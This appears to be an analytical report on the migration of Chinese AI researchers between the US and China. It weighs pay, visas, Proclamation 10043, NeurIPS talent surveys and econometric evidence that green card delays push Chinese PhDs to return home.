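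The pay gap has narrowed since then but has not closed. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times those at China's big technology firms, though Chinese offers are increasingly comparable. If today's students resemble those of 2013, a gap that large would still keep most of them in the United States. It would do less to keep the few whose American pay Chinese companies are willing to match.

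For academics, running a laboratory may matter more than salary. Some of the best evidence comes from Young Thousand Talents, a Chinese government programme that pays researchers under about 40 to move to China full-time. It offered places to more than 3,500 people between 2011 and 2017, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). That is about 500 a year, from all countries and across many sciences.

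Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied the first four cohorts of the Young Thousand Talents programme in a 2023 paper in *Science*, comparing 399 people who accepted an offer with 73 who turned one down. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarises the results in *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*. Of those who accepted, 14 percent had a faculty post abroad, compared with 89 percent of those who refused. Those who accepted had averaged about $4,400 in research grants and 2.4 papers a year, while those who refused had averaged about $30,400 and 2.9 papers.

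Most of the people who went back had been working in someone else's laboratory, and the programme offered them the chance to run their own. Shi and his colleagues matched each returnee with a similar scientist who had stayed in academia abroad. The returnees published 27 percent more papers than their matches, and 144 percent more as last author, the position that normally goes to the head of the laboratory. Much of that advantage disappeared once Shi and his colleagues accounted for funding and team size. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024) cites an earlier review that found recipients' output fell by 30 percent after they returned. That review compared recipients with their own past, not with people who stayed abroad, so both results can be true.

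The scientists who accepted were probably also more likely to hold temporary visas, since postdocs are usually younger and less settled than professors. What looks like the appeal of a laboratory could partly have been relief at no longer needing a visa. Comparing the two groups cannot separate these motives, but it suggests that a green card without a comparable job would not have kept many of them.

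Scientists who already had good posts abroad were harder to persuade to return in 2011–13, but they may be easier to persuade now. Ru and co-authors found that, between 2003 and 2022, the stronger half of Chinese scientists in the United States became about three percentage points more likely to return, relative to the weaker half. Almost all of that shift came from chemistry, so it may not hold for AI, where a strong researcher has far better-paid alternatives in American industry than a strong chemist does.

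### China's AI industry and its recruiters

Matt Sheehan, who led the Carnegie study, told Nikkei Asia that five or ten years ago Chinese AI researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced systems had few choices outside the United States, but that China now has many such opportunities. He spoke around the time of the December 2025 NeurIPS conference, in an article republished by KrASIA. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, told the same reporters that it was possible to do frontier work in China too.

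ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and the video platform Kuaishou had recruiting booths at the conference. The student also doubted the usual compromise of joining an American company's laboratory in Beijing, having heard that staff there could not use the same cloud services as colleagues in the United States. Such limits on American firms in China make a Chinese employer more attractive to someone in that position.

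CEIPA's *Multicultural Insights Study of Chinese Graduate Students* (2024), a survey of Chinese graduate students in the United States, also reports that they are increasingly returning because many see better prospects at home. CEIPA repeats a 2020 estimate that about 60 percent of all Chinese students in the United States would go back. That figure covers all types of degrees, so it does not conflict with the higher stay rate for PhDs.

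Chinese institutions have meanwhile made special offers to scientists hit by American funding cuts and scrutiny. Ling's *Wanted*, a South China Morning Post article that relied on an anonymous geologist in Beijing, reported that the offers included large salary packages. Recruiting of this kind can work even when conditions in China are much worse than in the United States. *Migrating Minds* (Fu, Jiang and Lan, 2025) studied Chinese scientists who earned US doctorates between 1945 and 1958. Thousands of Chinese students and scholars were in the United States in 1949, and more than a third had returned by the late 1950s to a poor country that had just been through a civil war.

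Fu and colleagues traced part of that return to an association that underground members and supporters of the Communist Party had set up on American campuses. Each additional association member near a university raised a Chinese graduate's chance of going home in a given year by about 0.3 percentage points, or 3.6 percent of the usual rate. Members in the graduate's own field had more than four times the effect of members in other fields. In the more than 100 accounts that Fu and colleagues read, returnees mostly credited the association with fellowship and news from home, and seldom with practical help. Unlike the association, today's recruiters can offer money and jobs. But the result suggests that researchers pay attention to what trusted colleagues have done, and a few well-regarded AI scientists moving to Beijing or Shenzhen could encourage others to follow.

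### Suspicion in the United States

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities, and published the results in the 2023 journal version of *Caught in the crossfire*. Seventy-two percent said they felt unsafe, more than a third felt unwelcome, 45 percent avoided applying for federal grants, and 61 percent had considered leaving the country.

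The survey probably overstates how many people were close to leaving. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, helped publicise the research, and scientists with something to fear had more reason to answer. Most of the scientists intended to stay. Considering a move is common, and Xie and colleagues counted far fewer annual departures than the 61 percent of Chinese scientists who had considered leaving would suggest.

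Even so, the answers are useful because many of the respondents were probably already permanent residents or citizens. A tenure-track professor has usually been in the United States for a decade or more, and universities can sponsor green cards early. A faster green card queue would not have eased these respondents' fear of being investigated over a grant form or a collaboration in Shanghai.

For younger researchers, suspicion is harder to separate from immigration rules, because the government acts on its suspicions partly through visas. The second Trump administration has begun revoking the visas of Chinese students with links to China's government. A green card would protect a new PhD from this much better than an F-1 or O-1 visa, but a security review could still exclude her from a defence project.

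### Family

Family is probably a common reason for returning to China, but it is the hardest to measure. Publication records don't show a parent's illness or a spouse's career, and returnees rarely discuss these when a university announces their appointment.

China limited most urban couples to one child from about 1980 to 2015, so many Chinese researchers now in their late twenties to mid-forties have no brother or sister to look after their parents. Lin, the invented graduate from Wuhan, might have parents approaching 60 when she finishes her doctorate in 2026. If she waits until 2036 for a green card, they will be nearly 70.

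Only US citizens can sponsor their parents for green cards, and a permanent resident must normally wait five years before applying for citizenship. Because of the green card queue, Lin could not bring her parents over permanently until about 2041, whereas a German labmate who got his green card in 2028 could sponsor his parents in about 2033. Nobody seems to have measured how many Chinese researchers leave because of this delay. A shorter wait would help those who want their parents near them in California, but only if their parents are willing to move.

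### Visas and the well-known returnees

People who have returned seldom name immigration status as the reason, and none of the sources below lists visas among the main ones. *Times Higher Education* listed unstable research funding, scrutiny of Chinese scientists, limits on promotion, China's larger budgets and the quality of work now possible there. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (July 2026) introduced its list by citing insufficient funding and too few chances for Chinese academics to lead projects. Hannas and colleagues, reviewing earlier press accounts, found patriotism, better working conditions and China's rise as a scientific power, along with complaints of racial hostility and government persecution.

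Researchers who have not yet decided mention visas more often. Nikkei Asia described the plans of three Chinese students at US universities, and two of them brought up immigration. A doctoral student at the University of Texas worried about what Trump might do, even though O-1 holders "should be OK". Another, at the University of Florida, was debating whether to seek permanent residence and a job at a defence company. The Texas student guessed that 70 percent of the AI researchers around them stayed and 30 percent returned to China. This is one person's impression, but it suggests more departures than the federal figures do.

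In *Jobs and Salaries of Chinese US-Granted STEM PhDs*, Kahn (2019) attributed the fall in the Chinese stay rate partly to the per-country limits on green cards.

The difference between what returnees and students say may come from which returnees the newspapers cover. Famous returnees tend to be senior, and senior people have often had a green card or US citizenship for years. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, renounced his US citizenship in 2016 while he was a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Pu Muming, a neuroscientist, renounced his in 2017. Zhu Songchun left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead a research programme on artificial general intelligence, and Harry Shum joined Tsinghua that year after a career as a Microsoft executive. Wu Yonghui had been at Google for about 17 years when he left for ByteDance in 2025. A shorter green card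 queue is unlikely to have mattered much to any of them after such long careers.

Other returnees were much younger. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. Yang Zhilin went home after his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Reports of their moves focus on what they went on to do, so it is hard to tell whether visa trouble played any part. The people most likely to leave because of a visa, such as graduates who have lost three H-1B lotteries, are also the least likely to be profiled in newspapers. If they take good jobs in Shenzhen, they may well describe the move as an opportunity and not mention the visa.

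Named cases are even less useful for estimating how many people return. Kim cites a count of at least 85 scientists and engineers who left posts in the United States for China, including two chip engineers from Apple. By Xie and colleagues' figures, about 20 times as many moved to China in 2021 alone. Journalists also choose whom to include. The *South China Morning Post*'s list of ten includes Omar Yaghi, a Nobel-winning chemist born in Jordan; Chen Peipei, who moved from Cambridge in England to Hong Kong; and Ling Haibin, listed as an AI scientist, who left Stony Brook University for Westlake University in Hangzhou. Such lists leave out Chinese AI researchers who turned down similar offers and stayed in the United States.

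## How many Chinese researchers now choose to come

Returnees account for only part of the change in where Chinese AI researchers work. Many more now build careers in China without ever moving to the United States, as most of DeepSeek's staff did. The best evidence comes from three surveys of NeurIPS authors. In 2025 the United States probably had more top Chinese AI researchers than ever, but its share of top researchers with Chinese first degrees had fallen sharply. The surveys mostly reflect choices made years earlier, so student visas and enrolment are a better guide to what young researchers are choosing now.

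### The three NeurIPS surveys

MacroPolo surveyed researchers who had papers at the 2019 and 2022 NeurIPS conferences before it closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a centre within the Carnegie Endowment, took over the project and published its third edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in September 2026. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of those authors from first degree to current employer. Like MacroPolo, they treated the country of a researcher's first degree as the researcher's country of origin.

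They found that from 2022 to 2025, the share of authors working in China rose from 27 to 41 percent, while the share working in the United States fell from 46 to 34 percent. The share with a first degree from China rose from 46 to 57 percent.

China's home retention rate also rose, from 57 to 69 percent. The rate is the share of researchers with a Chinese first degree who now work in China, including those who went abroad and came back. The equivalent rate was 89 percent for the United States, 77 percent for South Korea and 60 percent for Europe.

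Part of the change since 2022 could come from a new way of collecting the data. MacroPolo picked 186 papers at random from NeurIPS 2022 and looked up all 867 authors by hand. Ma and Yang used the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the website where they submit papers to the conference. AI coding tools helped process the data, and people checked the results (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Researchers who fill in a complete history may differ from those who don't.

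The Economist's separate count found that half of the 2025 authors had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Carnegie's figure for 2025 is seven percentage points higher, so the exact level is uncertain, but both counts show a large rise.

The 2022 retention rate is based on only about 400 people, so chance alone could have moved it five percentage points or more in either direction. A 12-point rise is probably too large to be due to chance.

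### A smaller share of a larger group

Ma and Yang also found that, among authors working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. This is compatible with the finding that more Chinese researchers are staying at home.

In 2022, 46 of every 100 authors had a first degree from China, and 43 percent of those, or about 20 people, worked abroad. In 2025, 57 of every 100 had a first degree from China, and 31 percent of those, or about 18 people, worked abroad. Over the same period, the number of authors of all origins working in the United States fell from 46 in every 100 to 34. The Chinese group abroad shrank by about a tenth and the total working in the United States by about a quarter, so Chinese researchers became a larger part of the US total.

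Not all Chinese researchers abroad are in the United States. In 2022, 38 percent of top researchers at US organisations had Chinese first degrees, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Adding Ma and Yang's four-point increase gives about 42 percent for 2025. Multiplying these shares by the number of top researchers at US organisations, and using Sheehan and Zhuang's figures for 2019, gives rough estimates for all three conferences.

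| Of every 100 NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29 | 46 | 57 |
| Of these, working in China | 11 | 26 | 39 |
| Of these, working outside China | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Of these, working in the US | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| All origins, working in the US | 59 | 46 | 34 |

On these figures, the United States employed or trained 56 percent of all Chinese-origin authors in 2019 and only about a quarter in 2025. The four-point rise is much weaker evidence of American appeal, because it starts from a 2022 figure that covers only about 400 US-based authors, and the true share may not have changed.

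The conference also grew. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) counted 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, and the number more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. If papers across each conference had as many authors as those in MacroPolo's samples, there were about 5,500 authors in 2019 and 12,400 in 2022. The number of Chinese-origin authors working in the United States would then have risen from about 900 in 2019 to 2,200 in 2022 and 3,700 in 2025. In China it would have risen from about 600 to 3,300 to 10,100 over the same years. The 2019 and 2022 totals are probably a little high, because they count people who wrote several papers more than once.

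The number of authors can rise faster than the number of people moving to the United States. Some of the 3,700 had already lived there for a decade when AI spread into their fields and they began publishing at NeurIPS. Laboratories in China that used to publish elsewhere also started submitting papers to NeurIPS. Their new authors raise China's home retention rate even if nobody has changed their mind about emigrating. The surveys cannot show how much of the rise came from researchers who were new to NeurIPS but had not moved.

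### What the 30-to-1 ratio compares

Ma and Yang reported a ratio of 30 to 1 between the two countries, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. Press accounts have often described this as comparing people moving in opposite directions. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) said one researcher makes the reverse move from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the US. The summary of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, refers to "the opposite journey". A reader could easily conclude that one Chinese researcher goes home for every 30 who stay.

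The ratio compares researchers of Chinese origin who work in the United States with researchers of American origin who work in China, so it does not measure returns. Origin is based on where a researcher earned a first degree. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, returned to China, but his first degree is from Tsinghua, so he would not appear on either side of the ratio. A Chinese citizen who earned a bachelor's degree at Berkeley and then moved back to Beijing would count as an American working in China.

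Even the fall in the ratio from 46 to 30 is weak evidence of a change. The 2022 sample contained about 150 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, so a ratio of 46 to 1 implies about three American-origin researchers in China. One more would have brought the ratio below 40.

Ma and Yang report a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China, but these figures may not show how many people moved that year. Both are close to the number of researchers who work in a country now minus the number who took their first degree there. If Ma and Yang calculated them that way, the figures add up moves over whole careers, including some made decades ago.

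Carnegie has also published two sets of figures for 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang's December 2025 article quoted the Paulson Institute's published results, which were 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China. Ma and Yang give 46 and 27 percent. They probably recalculated the figures, since their Chinese-origin share also differs from MacroPolo's, by one percentage point. Treating graduate students or authors with unclear employers differently could produce such gaps, which are smaller than MacroPolo's margin of error. If the American share started at 42 percent rather than 46, it fell by eight points in three years instead of twelve, but China overtakes the United States either way.

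### Proclamation 10043

Many Chinese researchers who might have appeared in the American figures would first have needed a student visa. On 29 May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which stops some Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research. It covers people who have studied, worked or done research at an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which the proclamation describes as an effort to acquire foreign technology for China's armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. President Biden left the proclamation in place, and it is still in force.

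The government has not published a list of the institutions. Burke (2021), in *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent*, pointed out that the policy can cover students who have done no military research, since a degree from a university with military ties is enough. He cited an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report that identified well over a hundred Chinese institutions with notable links to the military or intelligence services. He argued that a broad reading of the policy would cover all but a few major universities.

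Officials seem to have applied the proclamation more narrowly. In February 2021 CSET suggested that it could cover 11 civilian universities on the Commerce Department's export-control list. *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021) reports CSET's estimate that the measure could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. That was about a fifth of the Chinese students starting US graduate programmes in science and engineering. *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅), names Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications among the universities whose graduates have been refused visas. Tsinghua, the largest source of NeurIPS authors by The Economist's count, is on neither Huxiu's list nor the export-control list.

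The proclamation also affects people already studying in the United States. By 8 September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under it, and a spokeswoman described those affected as "a small subset" of Chinese students and scholars, The Express Tribune reported. The PIE News, an education news site, described a doctoral student who had been in the country since 2018, working on AI in transport. In her fifth year she visited her family in China and was refused a visa to return. She had to continue remotely and could not complete her doctorate. A green card would have protected her, because the proclamation restricts only temporary visas, but an applicant refused a visa at 22 never gets the chance to apply for a green card.

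The proclamation may also keep out students whose visas were never refused or revoked. Burke found that Chinese sources discussing it were unsure whom it covered. He warned that many students might not apply because they assumed they would be refused, and that universities might hesitate to admit people who might not get a visa.

The number of Chinese graduate students in the United States fell by about 23,000 between 2019–20 and 2025–26, from 137,000 to 114,000. By a rough calculation, the proclamation could account for anywhere from a quarter of that decline to all of it. If it kept out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year who would each have stayed for two years (as for a master's degree) to five (as for a doctorate), it would have reduced the total at any one time by 6,000 to 25,000. The true effect is probably towards the lower end, because universities could offer the same places to other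 Chinese applicants.

### Student visas in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has added restrictions on students of every nationality. In 2025 it paused new student visa interviews for about three weeks during the busy season, and when it resumed them it required applicants to make their social media accounts public. It also tightened checks on Chinese applicants in what it calls critical fields.

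US consulates issued 40,034 F-1 visas to Chinese students from May to August 2025, the months when most new students apply. That was 34 percent fewer than the 61,075 issued in the same months of 2024, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin's *特朗普再上台后中国留学生获签数量大减 美全球学签拒签率达十年最高* (2026). The worldwide refusal rate for US student visas reached a ten-year high.

F-1 student visas fell 46 percent for China and 60 percent for India in 2025 compared with the average of earlier years, according to a Center for Immigration Studies analysis reported in ANI's *US F-1 Student Visas to India, China Drop Sharply in 2025* (2026). The center is a think tank that wants fewer Chinese students for security reasons. The larger fall for India suggests that general measures mattered more that summer than those aimed at China. Visa counts do not separate refusals, delays and students who never applied,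 and they include undergraduates, so they do not show how many future AI researchers the United States lost.

In July 2026 the US government announced a rule that would limit student visa holders to a fixed stay of up to four years, where previously they could remain as long as their studies lasted. *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the administration argued the rule would reduce visa fraud and strengthen national security, while legal experts criticised it. Doctorates often take longer than four years, so many PhD students would need to apply for an extension before finishing. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) described growing concern among Chinese citizens studying in the United States or planning to.

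A federal judge blocked the rule on 14 September 2026, before it took effect. The University at Buffalo told students in *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause* that their status remained unchanged until the court rules further.

In October the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first OPT application and $30,000 for an extension. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported this in *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026). Lin is already in her first year of OPT. If the department adopts the charge before she applies for her extension in 2027, her university would have to pay $30,000 for her to keep working at a company. Some universities would probably refuse, or pass the cost to the student or her employer.

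The Institute of International Education (IIE), which tracks foreign enrolment, asked universities how students would respond to changes in OPT. Ninety-five percent said students would probably consider other countries if the government limited it. Universities have an interest in keeping the programme, and this is only their prediction, but any loss of students would clearly come early, when they are choosing where to do a doctorate.

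### Who is enrolling

The IIE's annual Open Doors report counted 254,458 Chinese students in the United States in 2025–26, including graduates on OPT. This was 4.3 percent fewer than a year earlier and the sixth annual fall in a row from a peak of about 373,000 in 2019–20. Since then, the number of undergraduates has roughly halved, from about 148,000 to 75,000, while the number of graduate students has fallen by 17 percent.

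Chinese enrollment in the United States has probably held up better in the fields closest to AI than it has overall. The share of Chinese students there who study mathematics or computer science has risen to 23.3 percent, or about 59,000 people, while the share who study business has fallen from 29 to 10.7 percent, according to Huxiu's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026).

The loss of Chinese undergraduates has little effect on the NeurIPS figures for Chinese-origin researchers, because a Chinese citizen with an American bachelor's degree counts as American. But it reduces the number of Chinese citizens who are already in the United States and know their professors when they apply for a doctorate.

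The newest figures are worse, though they cover all nationalities. In autumn 2026, 809 universities and colleges reported 15 percent fewer new international students than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). The institutions blamed visa applications, travel restrictions, costs and competition from other countries. About 277,000 people entered on student visas in August 2026, 28 percent fewer than two years earlier. But Indian graduate enrolment fell by 34 percent in 2025–26, so India accounted for a large part of the recent overall decline in international graduate students in the US.

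Chinese applicants who can get visas still need an American lab that can pay them. Huxiu reports that 42 leading research universities admitted 11 percent fewer new PhD students. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, new federal research awards fell by more than 20 percent in a year, and the incoming graduate class was almost 20 percent smaller than in 2024. Chinese students compete with everyone else for these places, and easier visas or green cards would not create more places.

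### Doctorates and jobs in China

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China already produced more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates than the United States, and that its numbers were growing faster. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a summary by Phoenix (凤凰网) of Ma's Washington Post article. A larger pool of graduates would raise the number of top researchers in China even if the same proportion left as before.

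Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* used OpenReview profiles to group 10,969 AI researchers by the year of their doctorate. The 2023 cohort was 7.9 times as large as the 2015 cohort, and 79 percent of those with a Chinese PhD now work in China. The growth figure is probably too high, since people who left research before OpenReview became common are less likely to have a profile. The atlas also suggests that researchers who return from abroad tend to do so seven to ten years later. If that pattern holds, some who earned American doctorates in the late 2010s may soon return.

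Many of China's graduates can find good jobs at home. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma called China's AI industry "formidable", naming DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are also giving engineers company shares to keep them from leaving.

### Visas or opportunity

Ma and Yang thought home retention probably rose because graduates can find work more easily in China's AI industry and because tighter visa rules make it harder to reach the United States. They did not estimate how much each cause contributed, and no published study appears to have separated the two effects.

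Researchers could run a better test with the NeurIPS data by comparing graduates of Beihang, who are often refused visas, with graduates of a similar university who usually get them. If the share going to the United States fell by the same amount in both groups after 2020, the proclamation would be unlikely to explain much of the fall. If the share fell more among Beihang graduates, the difference would give an estimate of the proclamation's effect.

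China's home retention rate rose from about 37 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2022, faster than in the next three years. Many of the 2022 authors had chosen where to do their doctorates before Trump signed the proclamation in mid-2020, so the proclamation can explain only part of that first increase. The pandemic also kept people at home, and US consulates in China were closed to ordinary visa applicants for much of 2020.

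India is a rough comparison because the proclamation does not apply to its citizens. MacroPolo found that nearly all top AI researchers with Indian first degrees worked abroad in 2019, but a fifth worked in India by 2022. Across all countries, the share of top researchers working outside their country of origin fell from 55 percent to 42 percent over those three years. This general decline suggests that some causes, such as the pandemic or growing AI industries at home, had little to do with American policy towards China.

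New restrictions, delays and fear of them probably account for most of the drop in student visas since 2025. China's universities and companies have grown steadily for years, which doesn't explain a sudden fall of a third in one summer. Very little of this drop can have shown up in the surveys yet. IANS noted that many researchers in the 2025 data had probably decided to study or work in America several years earlier. A student who failed to get a visa in summer 2025 might otherwise have published a first NeurIPS paper in 2027 and would have finished a doctorate in about 2030.

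Ma argued in the Washington Post that the United States should rescind Proclamation 10043 because American progress in AI depends heavily on researchers from China. Rescinding it would again allow visas for students whom consular officers now refuse. A shorter green card queue would not help those students, but it might influence others who can get a student visa and are choosing between a doctorate in the United States and one in Beijing.

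## Does a longer wait make people leave?

Chinese graduates differ from German ones in much more than the length of their green card wait, and China was a better place for a scientist to work in 2015 than in 2003, so comparing stay rates across nationalities or years cannot show whether the wait makes people leave. To isolate its effect, economists need a sudden change in the queue for some nationalities that barely affected others. They have used October 2005, when a lasting EB-2 queue appeared for people born in China and India.

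The most direct study is *The Impact of Permanent Residency Delays for STEM PhDs*, by two economists at Boston University. The 2018 version (Kahn and MacGarvie 2018) estimated that each extra year of delay lowered the share of Chinese PhDs who stayed in the United States by 2.4 percentage points. The version published in *Research Policy* (MacGarvie and Kahn 2020) put the figure at 2.1 points. At either rate, a five-year wait would mean that between ten and twelve fewer of every hundred Chinese graduates stayed.

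### The comparison

China and India both reached the per-country cap at times in the 1990s. A law passed in 2000 let applicants from a country over its cap use leftover visas, and by May 2001 the EB-2 queue was gone. It returned in October 2005, after worldwide demand had grown enough to use up the leftover visas. Over the next decade, other nationalities faced only a few short EB-2 delays, according to *Green Card Quotas and the Misallocation of Talent* (Diethorn, 2023).

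Kahn and MacGarvie used the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, the federal survey behind most of the stay rates given earlier. Their sample is 16,215 people who earned US STEM doctorates between 2001 and 2013 while on temporary visas and were working when surveyed. They began with 2001 because the government did not systematically follow earlier graduates who moved abroad. About 30 percent of the sample appear in more than one of the 2010, 2013 and 2015 surveys, which gives 22,470 observations. The graduates were in the United States in 68 percent of these observations. The share was 87.5 percent for Chinese graduates, 84.7 percent for Indian graduates and 54 percent for everyone else.

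They measured the delay as the gap between the current month and the EB-2 cutoff date in that month's Visa Bulletin, which is now five years and two months for Lin. Because cutoffs jump around, they averaged the gap over the 13 months from six months before graduation to six months after. The delay is zero for everyone who graduated before the queue appeared and for nationalities that had no queue.

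A simplified form of their regression is:

stayed in the US = b × (years of delay, if Chinese) + c × (1 if Indian with a delay of 5½ years or more) + nationality + graduation year + survey year + field + other characteristics + chance

The left side is 1 for a person working in the United States and 0 for anyone else, so b is the change in the probability of staying for each year of delay. The nationality terms allow for Chinese graduates being more likely to stay than others in every year. The graduation-year terms remove the effect of anything common to all foreign graduates of a given year, such as a recession. The other characteristics include age, marriage, children, university rank and several home-country factors, such as income per person and the strength of the country's science.

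As an invented example, suppose the share of Chinese graduates who stayed fell from 94 percent before the queue to 85 percent afterwards, while the share for other nationalities fell from 56 to 54 percent. The Chinese rate fell by nine points and the other rate by two, a difference of seven points. If the delay was three years, b is about −2.3 points per year of delay.

### What they found

The stay rate for Chinese graduates was 9.5 percentage points lower when there was a queue of any length at graduation. For Indian graduates it was 3.9 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Kahn and MacGarvie then estimated the effect separately for each length of delay, rounded to the nearest year.

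| Delay at graduation | Change in Chinese stay rate | Change in Indian stay rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −6.4 points | none in the data |
| 3 years | −10.2 | none in the data |
| 4 years | −8.5 | −1.6 (could be zero) |
| 5 years | −13.1 | −2.9 (could be zero) |
| 6 years | none in the data | −9.5 |
| 7 years | none in the data | −12.7 |
| 8 years | none in the data | −12.8 |

A straight line fits the Chinese column about as well as four separate numbers, so the paper gives a single figure of 2.4 points a year. Sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of about 1.6 to 3.2. For Indians, the paper reports a single drop of 8.9 points once the delay reaches five and a half years, or 10.6 points in the journal version.

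The evidence that waiting makes graduates leave is stronger than the evidence that each additional year has the same effect. A two-year wait had almost half the effect of a five-year wait, and graduates facing three years left more often than those facing four. Based on the separate estimates for each length of wait, cutting a five-year wait to three years would have kept about 3 more of every 100 Chinese graduates in the US, while eliminating it would have kept 13 more.

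Nearly everyone who seems to have left because of the delay went back to China. Each year of delay raised the share living in China by 2.1 percentage points and left the share living in third countries almost unchanged.

Kahn and MacGarvie suggested that Indians put up with longer waits partly because more of them could avoid the queue by marriage. Among PhDs in the United States, 10.8 percent of the Indian-born were married to an American citizen, compared with 2.8 percent of the Chinese-born. They also thought China had more to offer a returning scientist than India did. Diethorn adds that Indians found other ways around the queue. The number of EB-1 green cards going to Indians rose sevenfold between 2000 and 2019, while the number going to Chinese applicants rose by 16 percent, and more Indians sought permanent residence in Canada.

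### Could China's rise explain the result?

The queue for Chinese applicants lengthened while universities, companies and salaries in China improved. If those improvements drew more graduates home from about 2006, the regression could overstate the queue's effect. The control variables account for some of this, but they don't include pay. In the Zeithammer and Kellogg experiment, about 70 percent of Chinese students would have preferred to return to China if the salary were the same, so higher pay there could have drawn many graduates home even without a longer queue.

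Kahn and MacGarvie ran several tests of this rival explanation.

| Test | Effect of one year of delay on staying |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | −2.4 points |
| Allowing a separate straight-line trend for China | −1.9 |
| Only the 2010 survey for Chinese graduates, under 40 | −2.5 |
| Leaving out the recession years | −2.2 |
| Chinese who had a green card or citizenship at graduation | −0.6 (could be zero) |
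| Taiwanese, treated as if they faced China's queue | +3.3 |

The second row allows the Chinese stay rate to fall by the same amount each year for reasons unrelated to visas. The estimated effect remains, though its plausible range widens to between 0.5 and 3.4 points. This straight-line adjustment would not capture a pull from China that grew faster after 2005. A stricter test would let the Chinese rate move freely from year to year, but that would leave only small monthly changes in the queue to measure, so the paper does not use it.

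The third row excludes surveys from 2011 onward, when China's Thousand Talents program began recruiting younger scientists. That left only about 900 Chinese observations, but the effect was no smaller.

Chinese graduates who already held a green card are the most useful comparison. They saw the same improvements in China but did not have to queue, and the length of the queue made little or no difference to whether they stayed. They may also have been more settled, with American spouses or parents in the country, and so less tempted by what China offered. If the 0.6 points reflect China's growing appeal, subtracting them from 2.4 leaves 1.8, close to the 1.9 in the second row. Just under two points a year is therefore a better estimate from the working paper than its headline figure.

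The Taiwanese result is less reassuring. Taiwan has its own cap and never reached it, so China's queue should have had no effect on Taiwanese graduates. Kahn and MacGarvie took the positive figure as support because it shows no general drift home among similar people. But the figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, so something unrelated to the queue raised Taiwanese stay rates by more than three points for each year of supposed delay. An opposite effect of similar size among Chinese graduates could explain the whole result for China. Because only two countries faced a queue, the study comes close to a before-and-after comparison of one country, despite including thousands of people.

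Changes to the H-1B could also have affected these results. Congress's temporary increase in the H-1B cap ended in late 2003, and lotteries followed in 2007 and 2008. These changes applied to every nationality, but they may have hurt Chinese graduates more, because universities are exempt from the cap and only about a third of the Chinese graduates working in the United States were in academia, compared with half of those from countries other than China and India. However, Indians worked for companies as often as the Chinese and did not react to the shorter delays, so the H-1B changes are probably not the main cause.

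*Labor Mobility, Entrepreneurship, & Firm Monopsony* (Gupta, 2022) also found that workers responded to the queue when it appeared. In LinkedIn career records, Chinese and Indian employees moved between firms less after October 2005, and Gupta ruled out developments in China and India as the cause. This result concerns changing jobs, not leaving the country.

### When do people decide?

The surveys record where people live on one date, between one and 13 years after the doctorate, but not when they decided to leave. Kahn and MacGarvie assumed that graduates choose at about the time they finish, based on the queue at that time. To test this, they replaced the delay at graduation with the delay three years later for people who were more than three years past the degree and no longer postdocs. The estimated effect for Chinese graduates then disappeared.

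They took this as a sign that the decision comes early, but graduates' stated plans do not fully fit that explanation. If the queue led people to decide at graduation, the share planning to stay should have fallen about as much as the share who actually stayed. A year of delay lowered the share of Chinese graduates planning to stay by only 0.9 percentage points, and the drop among those not heading for a postdoc was not statistically significant. Among people with the same stated plans, each additional year of delay was still associated with a 1.5-point increase in departures.

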